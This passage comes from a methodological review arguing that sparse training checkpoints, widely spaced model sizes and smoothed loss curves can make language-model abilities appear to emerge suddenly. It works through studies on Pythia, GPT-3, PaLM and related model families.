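Biderman and colleagues also reported a sudden change much later in training. They tested whether models do better on questions about things that their training data mention often. In their introduction, they describe a "significant phase change" after 65,000 steps, or 45% of the run. Models with at least 2.8 billion parameters then start to show a correlation between accuracy and how often the relevant terms appear in the training data. Smaller models largely lack this correlation throughout training.

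One of their tests was multiplication, with a first number from 0 to 99 and a second from 1 to 50. For each checkpoint, they ranked the first numbers by how often each had occurred in the training data up to that point, then subtracted the accuracy on the rarest tenth from the accuracy on the most common tenth. The table shows this gap, in percentage points, for prompts that included four solved examples.

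| Step | 1B model | 2.8B model | 12B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13,000 | 7.8 | 12.6 | 13.2 |
| 39,000 | 11.8 | 33.6 | 29.0 |
| 65,000 | 12.8 | 34.4 | 47.0 |
| 91,000 | 11.0 | 46.4 | 58.0 |
| 117,000 | 11.0 | 66.6 | 72.4 |
| 143,000 | 12.8 | 66.0 | 75.6 |

These six of the 154 checkpoints are 26,000 steps apart. A change that was absent at step 65,000 and present at step 91,000 could have occurred anywhere in between, a span of 55 billion tokens. The suite has 25 more checkpoints within that span.

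The scores don't look much like a jump in that interval anyway. In both of the larger models, the gap had more than doubled by step 39,000. In the 12-billion model, it grew by 62.4 points between the first and last readings, passing 10% of that growth at 19.4 and 90% at 69.4. The readings at steps 39,000, 65,000 and 91,000 all lie between those two values, so if the gap only ever widened, the transition took at least 52,000 steps, more than a third of the run. Coarse sampling usually can't establish a minimum width for a change, but here three readings fell partway through it, which rules out a sudden jump, apart from noise in the scores.

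The strongest evidence for a change after step 65,000 comes from the 2.8-billion-parameter model with 16 solved examples, where the gap grows from 24.8 to 47.0 points by step 91,000. Part of that rise is a recovery from a dip, since the gap had been 30.6 points at step 39,000. Some of the growth may also reflect better arithmetic, because a model that gets almost every product wrong has little room to show a gap.

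The claim also covers addition and trivia questions, so multiplication alone can't refute it. But the paper's later case study says only that the gap "widens over the course of training", which fits the multiplication results better than "phase change" does.

### What the dense grid did show

Tigges and colleagues made the fullest use of Pythia's checkpoints, studying circuits, the small parts of a network that perform a particular task. In one of their four tasks, the model reads a sentence in which John and Mary go to a store and John gives a drink to someone, and it should predict "Mary" as the recipient. At each of the 154 checkpoints, for models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, they searched for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the whole model's performance.

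The components of these circuits appeared after similar numbers of tokens in models of different sizes. For example, name-mover heads, which copy the right name to the end of the sentence, emerged between 2 and 8 billion tokens. Pythia has three checkpoints in that range, at steps 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000. The timing is similar at that resolution, but heads that formed 900 steps apart in two models could first appear at the same checkpoint.

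Later in training, the evenly spaced checkpoints showed changes much more clearly. In the 160-million-parameter model, one name-mover head took on its role after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly lost it at about 30 billion, near step 14,300. The main successor head, which helps the model move from one item in a sequence to the next, lost its role towards the end of training, just as another head was taking on more of it. Performance on the tasks stayed about the same throughout. Evaluating only the finished model would miss these changes, and a grid with few late checkpoints could not show that one successor head took over as the other lost its role.

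Tigges and colleagues then checked whether the method these heads carried out for the John-and-Mary task had also changed, and found that it had stayed largely stable. They tested every checkpoint of the 160-million-parameter model after the circuit had formed, but only about a third of such checkpoints for the larger models.

All of these models saw the same data in the same order, which could by itself make them learn things at the same time. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) made it possible to check this in *PolyPythias* by training five Pythia sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with nine new seeds each. The seeds changed both the initial weights and the data order. The 45 new runs added about 7,000 checkpoints on the same 154-point schedule. In every size, benchmark accuracy still began to improve around step 1,000 on the tasks that models of this size can learn,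 so the timing does not depend on one particular data order. However, all runs shared a learning-rate schedule, which sets how large the weight adjustments are. Van der Wal and colleagues place the end of its warm-up phase, in which the adjustments grow, near step 2,000, so the schedule could be a common cause.

They also used every checkpoint to sort each run into stages. A statistical model assigned each checkpoint to one of five states, based on summary statistics of the weights such as their overall size and spread. In the 14-million-parameter model, the first change of state came at step 5,000 on average, with a standard deviation of 700 steps across seeds. In the 160-million-parameter model, it came at step 2,000 with a standard deviation of zero. This agreement is partly due to checkpoint spacing, because ten runs that changed at different times between steps 1,000 and 2,000 would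 all be dated to step 2,000. Two of the 410-million-parameter runs went badly wrong, and these stood out because their states did not follow the usual order.

Michaelov and colleagues extended the comparison beyond a single model family. They collected the probabilities that over 1,400 checkpoints gave to words in ordinary sentences, and tried to predict them from three simple quantities: how common the word is, how likely it is after the four preceding words, and how close it is in meaning to the context. Together these explained up to 98% of the variation. During training, the influence of word frequency first rose, then fell as the influence of the preceding words grew, and after that the changes slowed. Transformers and two other types of network, Mamba and RWKV, all went through this sequence.

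The Pythia analysis covers only 20 checkpoints, at steps that roughly double from 1 to 128,000, with the last at step 143,000. These are enough to put broad phases in order, but they date the boundary between two phases only to within a factor of about two. The finding that the phases are shared is therefore better supported than any claim about exactly when they begin.

### Checkpoints that nobody evaluated

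Twenty is a typical number of checkpoints to evaluate. In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) evaluated all 154 checkpoints of the 14-million-parameter model but only 20 for each of the other sizes, including the 410-million-parameter model they examined in detail. They studied words with several meanings, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". For each pair of sentences, they measured how far apart the model's internal representations of the word were, and tested how well these distances predicted people's ratings of how related the two uses are. The score is the share of variation in the ratings that the distances explain.

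Scores shifted markedly at steps 1,000 and 2,000, which Rivière and Trott call discontinuities, and the 14-million-parameter model had nearly reached its final score by step 2,000. Both grids include steps 512, 1,000 and 2,000 and no other checkpoints in that range, so the full grid's 134 extra evaluations made no difference to the main finding. They did give a more detailed view of a dip in the small model's score between steps 5,000 and 50,000, because the full grid has 44 checkpoints strictly between those steps and the short one has two. The dip was shallower when the researchers used the best layer at each checkpoint instead of the same layer throughout, so some of it may reflect information moving between layers.

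The mixed grid can also make a statistical summary misleading. Rivière and Trott report that a straight line against the logarithm of the training step explains about 85% of the variation in the small model's score over time. This is weak evidence for gradual growth. Only 11 of the 154 checkpoints come before step 1,000, and a score that stayed at zero up to step 512 and had its final value from step 1,000 onwards would give a figure of nearly 80%.

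To save computation, van der Wal and colleagues ran their benchmarks on a different selection of 27 checkpoints per run. These go from step 1,000 to step 3,000 and then continue every 10,000 steps, so they omit step 2,000, the only checkpoint in the converted induction-head window. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues, 2026) evaluated the same 27. The public Pythia benchmark results that Armeni and colleagues compared with their own measurements also cover these 27.

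Shirin Abkenar and colleagues tracked when models start to prefer correct word forms, such as "I love books" over "I love book". They found that fast improvement begins before 100 million tokens and levels off somewhere between 1 and 10 billion. They used only three Pythia checkpoints in that range, which helps explain why it is so wide.

| Study | Checkpoints per run | Those from step 512 to step 5,000 | Longest gap (steps) |
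|---|---|---|---|
| Biderman and colleagues, multiplication | 6 | none | 26,000 |
| Armeni and colleagues, noun lists | 18 | 512; 1,000; 2,000; 3,000; 4,000 | 50,000 |
| Michaelov and colleagues | 20 | 512; 1,000; 2,000; 4,000 | 64,000 |
| Rivière and Trott, larger models | 20 | 512; 1,000; 2,000; 5,000 | 43,000 |
| Van der Wal and colleagues, benchmarks | 27 | 512; 1,000; 3,000 | 10,000 |
| Shirin Abkenar and colleagues | 27 | 512; 1,000; 3,000 | 10,000 |
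| Rivière and Trott, 14M model | 154 | all six | 1,000 |

The number of checkpoints in a study is a poor guide to how well it covers a particular change. Armeni and colleagues used 18, including every available checkpoint between steps 128 and 4,000, so they covered the early transition as finely as the available checkpoints allow. In exchange, they left a gap between steps 50,000 and 100,000. A temporary loss of the ability there could have gone undetected, so their finding that retrieval "remained constant" after the transition is less certain than the rise.

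### Other suites and their gaps

At least one public suite has more checkpoints than Pythia. Van der Wal and colleagues list ten GPT-2 models from a 2021 Stanford project, in two sizes, with 600 checkpoints each. Each run covered about 210 billion tokens, so its checkpoints are on average 350 million tokens apart, a sixth of Pythia's usual spacing. These models are of little use for comparisons across scale because they come in only two sizes. The MultiBERTs include 25 finished models from different seeds, but only 28 intermediate checkpoints for each of five runs. A third project trained ten 7-billion-parameter models and analysed 21 checkpoints, none of which are public.

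Michaelov and colleagues trained and released a suite called Parc to compare architectures. It has six seeds each of a Pythia-style transformer, a Mamba model and an RWKV model, with 73 checkpoints per run. Each run lasted 4,000 steps of about half a million tokens, so the checkpoints are on average only about 29 million tokens apart. This spacing is ideal for studying the start of training, but the runs end at 2.1 billion tokens, just short of the window that Olsson and colleagues described. The study that introduced the suite also evaluated only ten of the 73 checkpoints.

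Newer and larger models tend to lack checkpoints from very early in training. The 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, ran its first training stage for 1,413,814 steps on 5.9 trillion tokens, or about 4.2 million tokens per step. Shirin Abkenar and colleagues evaluated it at step 0, at step 1,000, and then at increasingly long intervals. By step 1,000, the model had seen 4.2 billion tokens. In Pythia, the preference for correct word forms began to grow before 100 million tokens, a count OLMo 3 reaches within its first 24 steps. The researchers note that OLMo 3 has no public checkpoints near this point.

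Shirin Abkenar and colleagues describe three phases in Pythia (a flat start, rapid improvement and a plateau) but only two in the earlier OLMo 2, where the first two appear as one. Their earliest OLMo 2 checkpoint is also from step 1,000. The simplest explanation is that OLMo 2 had a flat start too, but it ended before that checkpoint.

### What density costs

Pythia's eight original sizes add up to about 24.7 billion parameters, so at two bytes per parameter, one checkpoint of each size takes up about 49 gigabytes. Storing 154 checkpoints of each size for both versions of the training data takes about 15 terabytes. The 12-billion-parameter model accounts for about 3.7 terabytes per version, at 24 gigabytes per checkpoint. Saving one version of that model at all 143,000 training steps would take about 3.4 petabytes.

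Those figures cover only the weights needed to run the model. Resuming training from a checkpoint also requires the optimizer state, the running averages that the training program uses to adjust each weight. A common setup stores 14 bytes per parameter in total, so a resumable checkpoint of the 12-billion-parameter model takes up 168 gigabytes, and 154 of them take up 26 terabytes.

Evaluation can take very little computation or a great deal, depending on the test. Running a model takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. A test of 1,000 questions with 100 tokens each therefore needs $2 \times 12\times10^{9} \times 10^{5} = 2.4\times10^{15}$ operations for the 12-billion-parameter model. A processor that manages $10^{14}$ useful operations per second finishes in 24 seconds, and all 154 checkpoints take about an hour. For a test this small, downloading the checkpoints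 takes longer than running them, at more than eight hours over a one-gigabit-per-second connection.

Evaluating one checkpoint on a large collection of benchmarks totaling 10 million tokens takes 40 minutes, and evaluating the full set of checkpoints takes more than four days. Multiple seeds add to this. Evaluating every checkpoint from all 50 PolyPythias runs would require 7,700 evaluations, compared with 1,350 for the 27-checkpoint selection. Studying a network's internals takes even more compute, which is why Tigges and colleagues left the 6.9- and 12-billion-parameter models out of their circuit search.

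The team that trains a model can avoid most of the storage by testing the model during the run. For the 12-billion-parameter model, the 1,000-question test takes less than 2% of the computation of a single training step. But testing during the run covers only the abilities that someone thought to test at the time. Researchers can use stored weights to study a new question years later, as Rivière and Trott did with ambiguous words.

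Saving checkpoints more often requires little extra storage when it is limited to a short stretch of training. Saving the 12-billion-parameter model every 100 steps between steps 512 and 3,000 would have added 22 checkpoints and about 530 gigabytes, increasing the model's existing set by 14%. The induction-head window would then have contained 12 checkpoints instead of one.

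## Few model sizes: how a smooth scaling curve comes to look like a threshold

The most expensive points to add to a scaling curve are at the large end, where most reported thresholds lie. Wei and colleagues, who list the model sizes in their appendix, drew their main examples of emergent abilities from five model families: GPT-3 from OpenAI, LaMDA and PaLM from Google, and Gopher and Chinchilla from DeepMind.

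| Model family | Number of sizes | Second-largest (parameters) | Largest (parameters) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | 13 | 69 billion | 137 billion | 2.0 |
| GPT-3 | 8 | 13 billion | 175 billion | 13 |
| Gopher | 4 | 7.1 billion | 280 billion | 39 |
| Chinchilla | 4 | 7.1 billion | 70 billion | 9.9 |
| PaLM | 3 | 62 billion | 540 billion | 8.7 |

The Gopher family has no model between 7.1 and 280 billion parameters, a roughly 40-fold gap. Pythia has six sizes across a 40-fold range, from 70 million to 2.8 billion.

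Wei and colleagues give a single scale of emergence for each of nine abilities that models show when prompted with a few examples. For seven of them, that scale is the size of the largest model in the family. GPT-3 adds four- and five-digit numbers at 175 billion parameters but not at 13 billion. Gopher beats chance on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answering, at 280 billion but not at 7.1 billion. In cases like these, only one model lies above the threshold, so the data show only that the threshold is somewhere between that model's size and the next smaller one. Because the curve ends there, nobody knows where the score would have levelled off, and the total change and the 10–90% transition width are therefore unknown.

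LaMDA is the exception, because above 17 million parameters none of its sizes is more than 3.4 times the one before. Its score on a set of arithmetic problems stays close to zero at size after size, then rises between the 29-billion and 69-billion-parameter models. Those two sizes differ only by a factor of 2.4, so missing sizes are a poor explanation for the long flat stretch. The metric is a more likely explanation, because the loss on the same problems was already falling in the smaller models. Even so, Wei and colleagues describe an "elbow" in the loss at the point where the score starts to rise. The 69-billion model also trained on more than twice as many tokens as the 29-billion one, so size was not the only thing that changed.

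### A 26-fold gap

Besides their well-known argument about metrics, Schaeffer and colleagues name two other causes of apparent emergence. One is a test with too few questions to distinguish a small model's accuracy from zero. The other is "insufficiently sampling the larger parameter regime", or testing too few large models. This second cause would remain even with a continuous metric and unlimited test questions.

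Their own experiments on GPT-3 were limited to the four sizes OpenAI offered: 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The largest is 26 times the size of the next. Changing the metric and lengthening the test both made the jumps in arithmetic disappear, but they could not add a size to OpenAI's model family. They came closest to testing the effect of missing sizes with small image networks that classify handwritten digits. Accuracy rose smoothly with size. When they required several digits in a row to be right and plotted only a few sizes, a threshold appeared. Because they made both changes together, the result does not show how much of the threshold came from the missing sizes.

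Arithmetic can separate the two. Suppose a score follows a logistic curve in $x$, the base-10 logarithm of the number of parameters:

$$f(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-4(x-10.5)}}.$$

The score reaches 50% at about 32 billion parameters. It passes 10% at 8.9 billion and 90% at 112 billion, so the transition takes a 12.5-fold increase in size. Few people would call that sudden. Yet the four GPT-3 sizes would score 0.000, 0.004, 0.06 and 0.95, because the whole transition falls between the two largest sizes. Models with 13, 30 and 70 billion parameters would have scored 0.18, 0.48 and 0.80.

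As with checkpoints, the line joining the two largest models is less steep than the true curve at its midpoint. The line rises by 0.63 for each tenfold increase in size, while the curve's slope at the midpoint is 1.00. The results seem to show a threshold because three points are near the floor, one is near the ceiling and none are in between.

### The emergence score

Researchers have tried to replace the visual impression with a number. The developers of BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200 tests for language models, introduced an index called "breakthroughness", which Schaeffer and colleagues call the emergence score. For models sorted by size, with scores $y_1,\dots,y_N$, it is

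$$E=\frac{\operatorname{sign}\!\left(\arg\max_i y_i-\arg\min_i y_i\right)\left(\max_i y_i-\min_i y_i\right)}{\sqrt{\operatorname{median}_i\,(y_{i+1}-y_i)^2}}.$$

The numerator is the full range of the scores, made negative if the best-scoring model is smaller than the worst-scoring one. The denominator is the typical difference in score between neighbouring sizes, based on a median. If most neighbours differ by little and one pair differs by a lot, the big step widens the range but barely affects the median, so the index is high.

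The formula uses only the order of the model sizes, not their values, so the index depends heavily on which sizes someone happened to train. For a straight line through $N$ evenly spaced points, every difference between adjacent points is the range divided by $N-1$, so the index equals $N-1$. The same line has an index of 3 with four sizes and 11 with twelve.

The table applies the index to the logistic curve above and to a straight line in $x$, on four different grids.

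| Sizes | Logistic curve | Straight line | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The four GPT-3 sizes | 16.0 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| All eight GPT-3 sizes | 97 | 9.3 | 10 |
| The four sizes plus 13, 30 and 70 billion | 7.1 | 7.0 | 1.0 |
| Twelve evenly spaced sizes, 350 million to 175 billion | 13.3 | 11.0 | 1.2 |

The same logistic curve looks about four times as abrupt as a straight line when sampled at the four GPT-3 sizes, but only 1.2 times as abrupt at twelve evenly spaced sizes. As the even spacing gets finer, the ratio settles at about 1.5, so the twelve-point figure slightly understates how abrupt the curve is.

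The second row shows why counting model sizes is not enough. Three of the four models it adds have 2.7 billion parameters or fewer, where the curve is nearly flat. These small models shrink the median difference but leave most of the top gap open, so the index rises sixfold. Adding three large models would have helped far more than adding any number of small ones.

With three model sizes, the index cannot detect a jump. There are only two differences between successive scores, and the median of their squares is just the average of the two. The index therefore cannot exceed 2, which is its value for a straight line. A perfect jump, with scores of 0, 0 and 1, gives 1.4. Wei and colleagues judged by hand that 67 BIG-Bench tasks were emergent, and 42 of them first rose above chance with PaLM, which has three sizes. The index could not have supported those 42 judgements from PaLM's scores alone.

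Ties cause the opposite problem. If more than half of the neighbouring pairs have equal scores, the denominator is zero, so even a tiny difference in one other pair makes the index infinite. Small models often tie at zero on a short test.

Researchers who used the index seem to have noticed that it was unreliable. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022) used it with a companion index of linearity to pick out 6 breakthrough tasks and 12 linear ones, but the two indices were not enough, so the researchers also checked the curves by eye. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) applied both indices to separate seeds, which adds another source of variation. Schaeffer and colleagues say that a high score only suggests emergence, and they supplemented it with hand-labelled data. They also warn that with at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics per task and about 10 model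 families, there are enough combinations for some to look like jumps by chance. Those figures multiply to roughly 88,000 combinations, though Schaeffer and colleagues put the total at about a million.

### What one larger model can overturn

A missing size at the end of the range can mislead more than one in the middle, because the plot shows no gap. The Inverse Scaling Prize was a competition to find tasks on which larger language models do worse. It gave awards to eleven tasks, based on results from models of up to 280 billion parameters. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, then ran the same tasks on PaLM models of 1, 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. The largest was trained with about five times as much compute as any model in the original evaluation.

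With the new models included, performance still got steadily worse with size on only four of the eleven tasks. On six, it fell and then recovered, and on one it improved throughout.

The six U-shaped tasks are a useful warning about extrapolation but weak evidence about the shape of the recovery. Four model sizes are enough to show that a curve turned but not whether it turned sharply, since the next-largest model is almost nine times smaller than the 540-billion-parameter one. The first point is also questionable because the 1-billion-parameter model was trained on 40 billion tokens and the others on 780 billion, so part of the early decline is a comparison between a briefly trained model and a fully trained one.

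The task that improved throughout probably has a different explanation. PaLM got better on it even across sizes where other model families got worse, so the change of family mattered, and the extra size may not have contributed.

Wei, Kim and colleagues suggest that medium-sized models learn to do a tempting wrong task, which larger ones can ignore, but they did not test this. They also point out that a U-shaped curve doesn't guarantee competence, since on many of these tasks the largest model still did no better than the smallest, or stayed near chance. *Inverse Scaling* (2023), the paper on the competition's results, reports a reversal in the other direction, in which resistance to prompt injection (instructions hidden in the text a model is processing) first improved with size and then got worse.

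A flat curve can also turn upward at larger sizes. GPT-3 failed to beat chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, even at 175 billion parameters. Wei and colleagues recount that GPT-3's developers thought its architecture or training objective might be the cause, and proposed a model that reads text in both directions. PaLM later passed the test at 540 billion parameters without that change. Either GPT-3's sizes stopped too early or PaLM's training was better, and it is hard to tell which because the models on either side of the threshold come from different families.

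### Different families on one curve

Pooling model families fills the gaps between sizes on the horizontal axis, but it also introduces other differences between the models, including in their training data, design and later fine-tuning.

On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, PaLM's 62-billion-parameter model beats chance, while LaMDA at 137 billion and GPT-3 at 175 billion do not. If these models were plotted together by size, the ability would seem to appear at 62 billion parameters and disappear at 137 billion. Size is an unlikely explanation for that pattern, and Wei and colleagues suggest that better training data and differences in architecture may be responsible. If the largest model had been the one with these advantages, the same difference would have looked like a threshold.

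*Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* gives an example. Son, Ko and Choi (2025) wrote 100 questions that combine Korean customs with several steps of arithmetic, such as working out someone's zodiac sign from their age and how politely they speak. They plotted 19 models' scores against training compute and reported that scores were near zero below $2\times10^{25}$ arithmetic operations and rose sharply above that.

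They place the sudden rise between EXAONE 3.5 32B, from the South Korean company LG, and Qwen2.5 14B, from the Chinese company Alibaba. The models average 1% and 8%, a difference of seven correct answers out of a hundred, and the two companies trained them on different data.

The stated threshold of $2\times10^{25}$ also looks wrong. Son and colleagues estimate compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. This gives $1.5\times10^{24}$ for the Qwen model, which trained on 18 trillion tokens, and roughly $1.2\times10^{24}$ for the EXAONE model, which trained on about a third as many. Both figures are less than a tenth of the stated threshold.

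The detailed results allow a fairer comparison, one family at a time.

| Family | Average score at each size |
|---|---|
| EXAONE 3.5 | 2.4B: 0%; 7.8B: 0%; 32B: 1% |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5B: 0%; 1.5B: 0%; 7B: 0%; 14B: 8%; 32B: 8%; 72B: 12% |
| Llama 3.1 to 3.3 | 1B: 0%; 3B: 0%; 8B: 0%; 70B: 6%; 405B: 12% |

Within Qwen2.5, the score rises above zero somewhere between 7 and 14 billion parameters, then gains only four points while the size grows fivefold. A model that gets none of 100 questions right could still have a true accuracy of up to about 3%, so the step from 7 to 14 billion may be smaller than it looks. The Llama sizes span three releases, and their gap from 8 to 70 billion is too wide to show much about how quickly the score rises with size.

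The high scores come from other model families. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 30%, and its o1, which reasons at length before it answers, scored 45%. OpenAI does not publish the sizes of these models, so their positions on a compute axis are estimates. Son and colleagues doubt that the threshold is real because errors accumulate over the steps of each question, but the mixture of model families is enough to cast doubt on it without that argument.

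### A threshold between 2.9 and 13.4 billion

A single family with eight sizes should be a better basis for a threshold. *Lying Is Just a Phase* (Amin, 2026) used the eight original Pythia sizes to compare changes in truthfulness, measured by the TruthfulQA test, with changes in the ability to choose the likeliest continuation of an everyday scene, measured by the HellaSwag test. For each pair of neighbouring sizes, Amin divided the change in the TruthfulQA score by the change in the HellaSwag score. A negative ratio means that truthfulness fell as the other ability rose. The paper reports a "sharp regime transition" at about 3.5 billion parameters, where the ratio turns positive.

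Eight models give only seven ratios, each comparing two neighboring sizes. The sign change is estimated at 3.5 billion parameters, between Pythia's 2.8- and 6.9-billion models. The 95% confidence interval runs from 2.9 to 13.4 billion, past the largest Pythia model, at 12 billion. Amin attributes the width of the interval partly to the spacing of the sizes. The data are therefore compatible with a sign change anywhere in the upper part of Pythia's range, or just beyond it.

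The word "sharp" has even less support. Amin describes the ratio as

$$\gamma(N)=\gamma_0\,\log_{10}(N/N_c),$$

where $N_c$ is the critical size. This is a straight line on a logarithmic axis. It passes through zero at $N_c$ as any sloping line must pass through zero somewhere, and its slope there is the same as everywhere else. A change of sign may well matter, but nothing about it has to be sudden.

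In the main result, the two test scores have a correlation of −0.989 across Pythia, which Amin presents as the pattern below the threshold. A permutation test, which checks how often shuffled data would do as well, gives a probability of 0.00004. Only six Pythia models have fewer than 3.5 billion parameters, and six scores can be ordered in just 720 ways, so the lowest probability the test could give for them is about 0.001. The result must therefore include all eight models. With a correlation that close to −1, the two largest models are unlikely to have reversed the trend, and much of the evidence for a positive correlation above the threshold comes from other model families.

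Those families do not fill the gap, because the full study's 63 base models come from 16 families, an average of about four each. Falcon has three models, which give two ratios, and the paper puts its critical size at 7 billion parameters. For OPT, the paper gives 0.12 billion, the size of the smallest OPT model in the study.

Even in a dense grid of sizes, the models could differ in more than size. Pythia's 1-billion-parameter model has 16 layers, while the next smaller and next larger models have 24, and Amin acknowledges that this partly explains a dip in one of the measurements at that size. Amin argues that layer count cannot explain the change of sign, since OLMo's 1-billion-parameter model also has 16 layers and shows a ratio of zero where Pythia's is −0.64. But OLMo's ratio comes from only two models, and OLMo and Pythia differ in more than layer count.

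### How four sizes can hide a jump

Testing few sizes can also hide a real threshold. In *Measuring Emergent Capabilities of LLMs for Software Engineering*, O'Brien, Rodriguez-Cardenas and colleagues (2024) looked for emergence in the CodeGen code-writing models, which have 350 million, 2.7 billion, 6.1 billion and 16.1 billion parameters. They had the models fix bugs, translate code and describe code changes. Because so few points are hard to judge by eye, they fitted a straight line to the scores and measured how far the scores lay from it. They counted a typical distance above 0.10, on a scale from 0 to 1, as a possible sign of emergence. They found no emergent gains.

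The test had little power to detect a sudden jump. Suppose the three smaller models had scored zero and the largest 0.65. A straight line fitted to these four points misses them by 0.08 on average. The root-mean-square distance, which gives larger misses more weight, is 0.096. Both are under the limit, so the method would class a leap from 0% to 65% as predictable growth. The line fits well because O'Brien and colleagues plotted size on a linear axis, where the largest model is so far to the right of the others that the line can tilt to pass close to it. With scores of 0, 0, 0 and $J$, the average distance is $0.12J$, so the largest model would have to score above 0.83 to fail on that measure.

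In practice, the models did poorly at most of the tasks, and no such leap is hidden in the data. On bug fixing, the highest exact-match score in the worked example is 1%. The negative result is believable for these four sizes, regardless of the test, because the scores barely moved. O'Brien and colleagues say their conclusion covers only the sizes they studied, and they call for model families with more closely spaced sizes.

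### Why the large end stays empty

The compute needed for training explains most of the gaps between model sizes. If every model in a family trains on the same number of tokens, compute is roughly proportional to size. The three smaller GPT-3 models that Schaeffer and colleagues used would together have taken about 5% as much compute as the largest. Adding models of 30 and 70 billion parameters would have taken another 57%. With twelve sizes evenly spaced on a log scale up to 175 billion, the eleven smaller models would together take 1.3 times as much compute as the largest.

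A company trying to build the best model it can has little reason to pay for training many large models. Small models are cheap enough to train as trial runs, so model families tend to have many sizes where the curve is flat and very few where it rises.

### Checkpoints as extra points

One way to get more points without training more models is to use checkpoints from existing ones. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens, and saved a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens. They plotted test scores against training loss instead of size, which gave nearly 200 points rather than the three they would have had on a scaling curve.

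On twelve tests in English and Chinese, checkpoints with the same loss had about the same score, whichever model they came from. On eight of the tests, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, two sets of exam questions and two sets of mathematical word problems, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2 and then began to improve. This threshold was roughly the same for all four tests and all three model sizes.

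This is better evidence for a threshold than any of the sparse curves above, because there are many points on both sides of it. When Du and colleagues replaced accuracy on the two exam tests with continuous measures based on the probability of each answer, performance still did not beat guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2.

But this threshold is a place where improvement starts, and it does not have to be a jump. Du and colleagues write that scores "gradually" climb beyond it. Their definition of an emergent ability sets performance at zero above a critical loss $\eta$ and lets it follow some rising curve $f(L)$ as the loss $L$ falls further. Nothing requires that curve to be steep. With a fixed amount of training data, they relate loss to size by

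$$L(N)=L_\infty+\left(\frac{N_0}{N}\right)^{\alpha},$$

where $L_\infty$ is the loss that no amount of scaling removes, and $N_0$ and $\alpha$ are constants. The critical loss then corresponds to a critical size, $N_0(\eta-L_\infty)^{-1/\alpha}$. Below that size the score is flat, and above it the score rises smoothly. A family with no model just above the critical size would show a leap.

The result is also evidence against tying an ability to a certain model size, because the 1.5-billion-parameter model passes the threshold too if it trains for long enough. A range such as "between 13 and 175 billion parameters" therefore depends on the amount of training one model family received as much as on the ability.

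Plotting performance against loss also distorts the curve, because loss falls more and more slowly as training goes on. If the part of the loss above $L_\infty$ shrinks as the power −0.3 of the number of tokens, halving that part requires multiplying the total number of tokens by about ten. A rise in performance that spans a short stretch of the loss axis may therefore take up most of a training run.

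### Is a half-trained large model a small model?

Using checkpoints this way assumes that a large model partway through training can stand in for a smaller one that has finished, which may not be true. Training programs usually lower the learning rate towards the end of a run, which reduces the loss further, and a checkpoint from the middle is saved before this happens. A large model trained on little text may also have learned different things from a small one trained on much more, even if their average losses match.

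Du and colleagues checked this by training 28 more models from scratch, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters and 33 to 500 billion tokens. Each model had a learning-rate schedule that ended when its training did. The finished models fell largely on the same curves as before, which answers the objection well for the eight tests with steady improvement.

This does not answer the question for the other four tasks. None of the 28 models got far enough to score clearly above chance on the exam questions or the word problems, so all the points beyond the threshold come from checkpoints of the three long runs. These four tasks are the ones that show the threshold, and it remains untested whether finished models of different sizes would rise above chance on them at the same loss.

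One exception in the study fits the objection. Du and colleagues also read losses and scores off the published plots for LLaMA, a model family from Meta, and most of the points again fell on a common curve. Early in its training, though, the 65-billion-parameter model did worse than smaller models with the same loss. Du and colleagues think smoothing of the published curves may be the cause, since it distorts the first points most and the mismatch is limited to the first 10% of training tokens. A real difference between a barely trained large model and a well-trained small one would produce the same mismatch, and they did not have the LLaMA checkpoints that could settle which explanation is right.

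The common curve also holds only within one setup. Loss depends on the training text and the tokenizer, so a loss of 2.2 in these models is not equivalent to a loss of 2.2 in another family. Checkpoints can fill the gaps between model sizes within a family, but plotting against raw loss does not make it safe to pool models from different families.

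## Smoothing and downsampling of logged curves: how a sudden change is shrunk, delayed and spread out

Du and colleagues suspected that smoothing had distorted the first points of LLaMA's published curves. Most published loss curves are smoothed because each batch contains different text, which makes the raw loss fluctuate from step to step. TensorBoard and Weights & Biases, two common tools for viewing loss curves, smooth the logged values. On long runs they also leave many values out, because a chart has room for only so many points. Either operation can disguise a sudden change. Unlike an unsaved checkpoint, though, the missing values are often still in the log.

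### The formulas behind the slider

An exponential moving average (EMA) mixes each new value with the previous smoothed value. If $x_t$ is the logged value at step $t$ and the average starts from $s_0=0$, then

$$s_t=\beta s_{t-1}+(1-\beta)x_t,\qquad \hat{s}_t=\frac{s_t}{1-\beta^t},$$

and the chart shows $\hat{s}_t$. The user sets the smoothing weight $\beta$, between 0 and 1, with a slider. Dividing by $1-\beta^t$ is a start-up correction, without which the curve would begin near zero. The sample code in Weights & Biases' *Smooth line plots* follows these formulas, which according to Weights & Biases' *What formula do you use for your smoothing algorithm?* match TensorBoard's.

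TensorBoard's smoothing used to give too much weight to the first readings of a run. A user, alexirpan (2017), reported this and proposed a correction in *Tensorboard smoothing is biased to initial values*. If an EMA with $\beta=0.99$ starts from the first reading, that reading still has 91% of the weight at step 10. The correction above reduces this to just under 10%.

Weights & Biases also offers a running average, which for an odd window of $k$ points is

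$$r_t=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=-(k-1)/2}^{(k-1)/2}x_{t+j},$$

and Gaussian smoothing, which gives the most weight to the nearest points:

$$q_t=\frac{\sum_u x_u\,e^{-(u-t)^2/2b^2}}{\sum_u e^{-(u-t)^2/2b^2}}.$$

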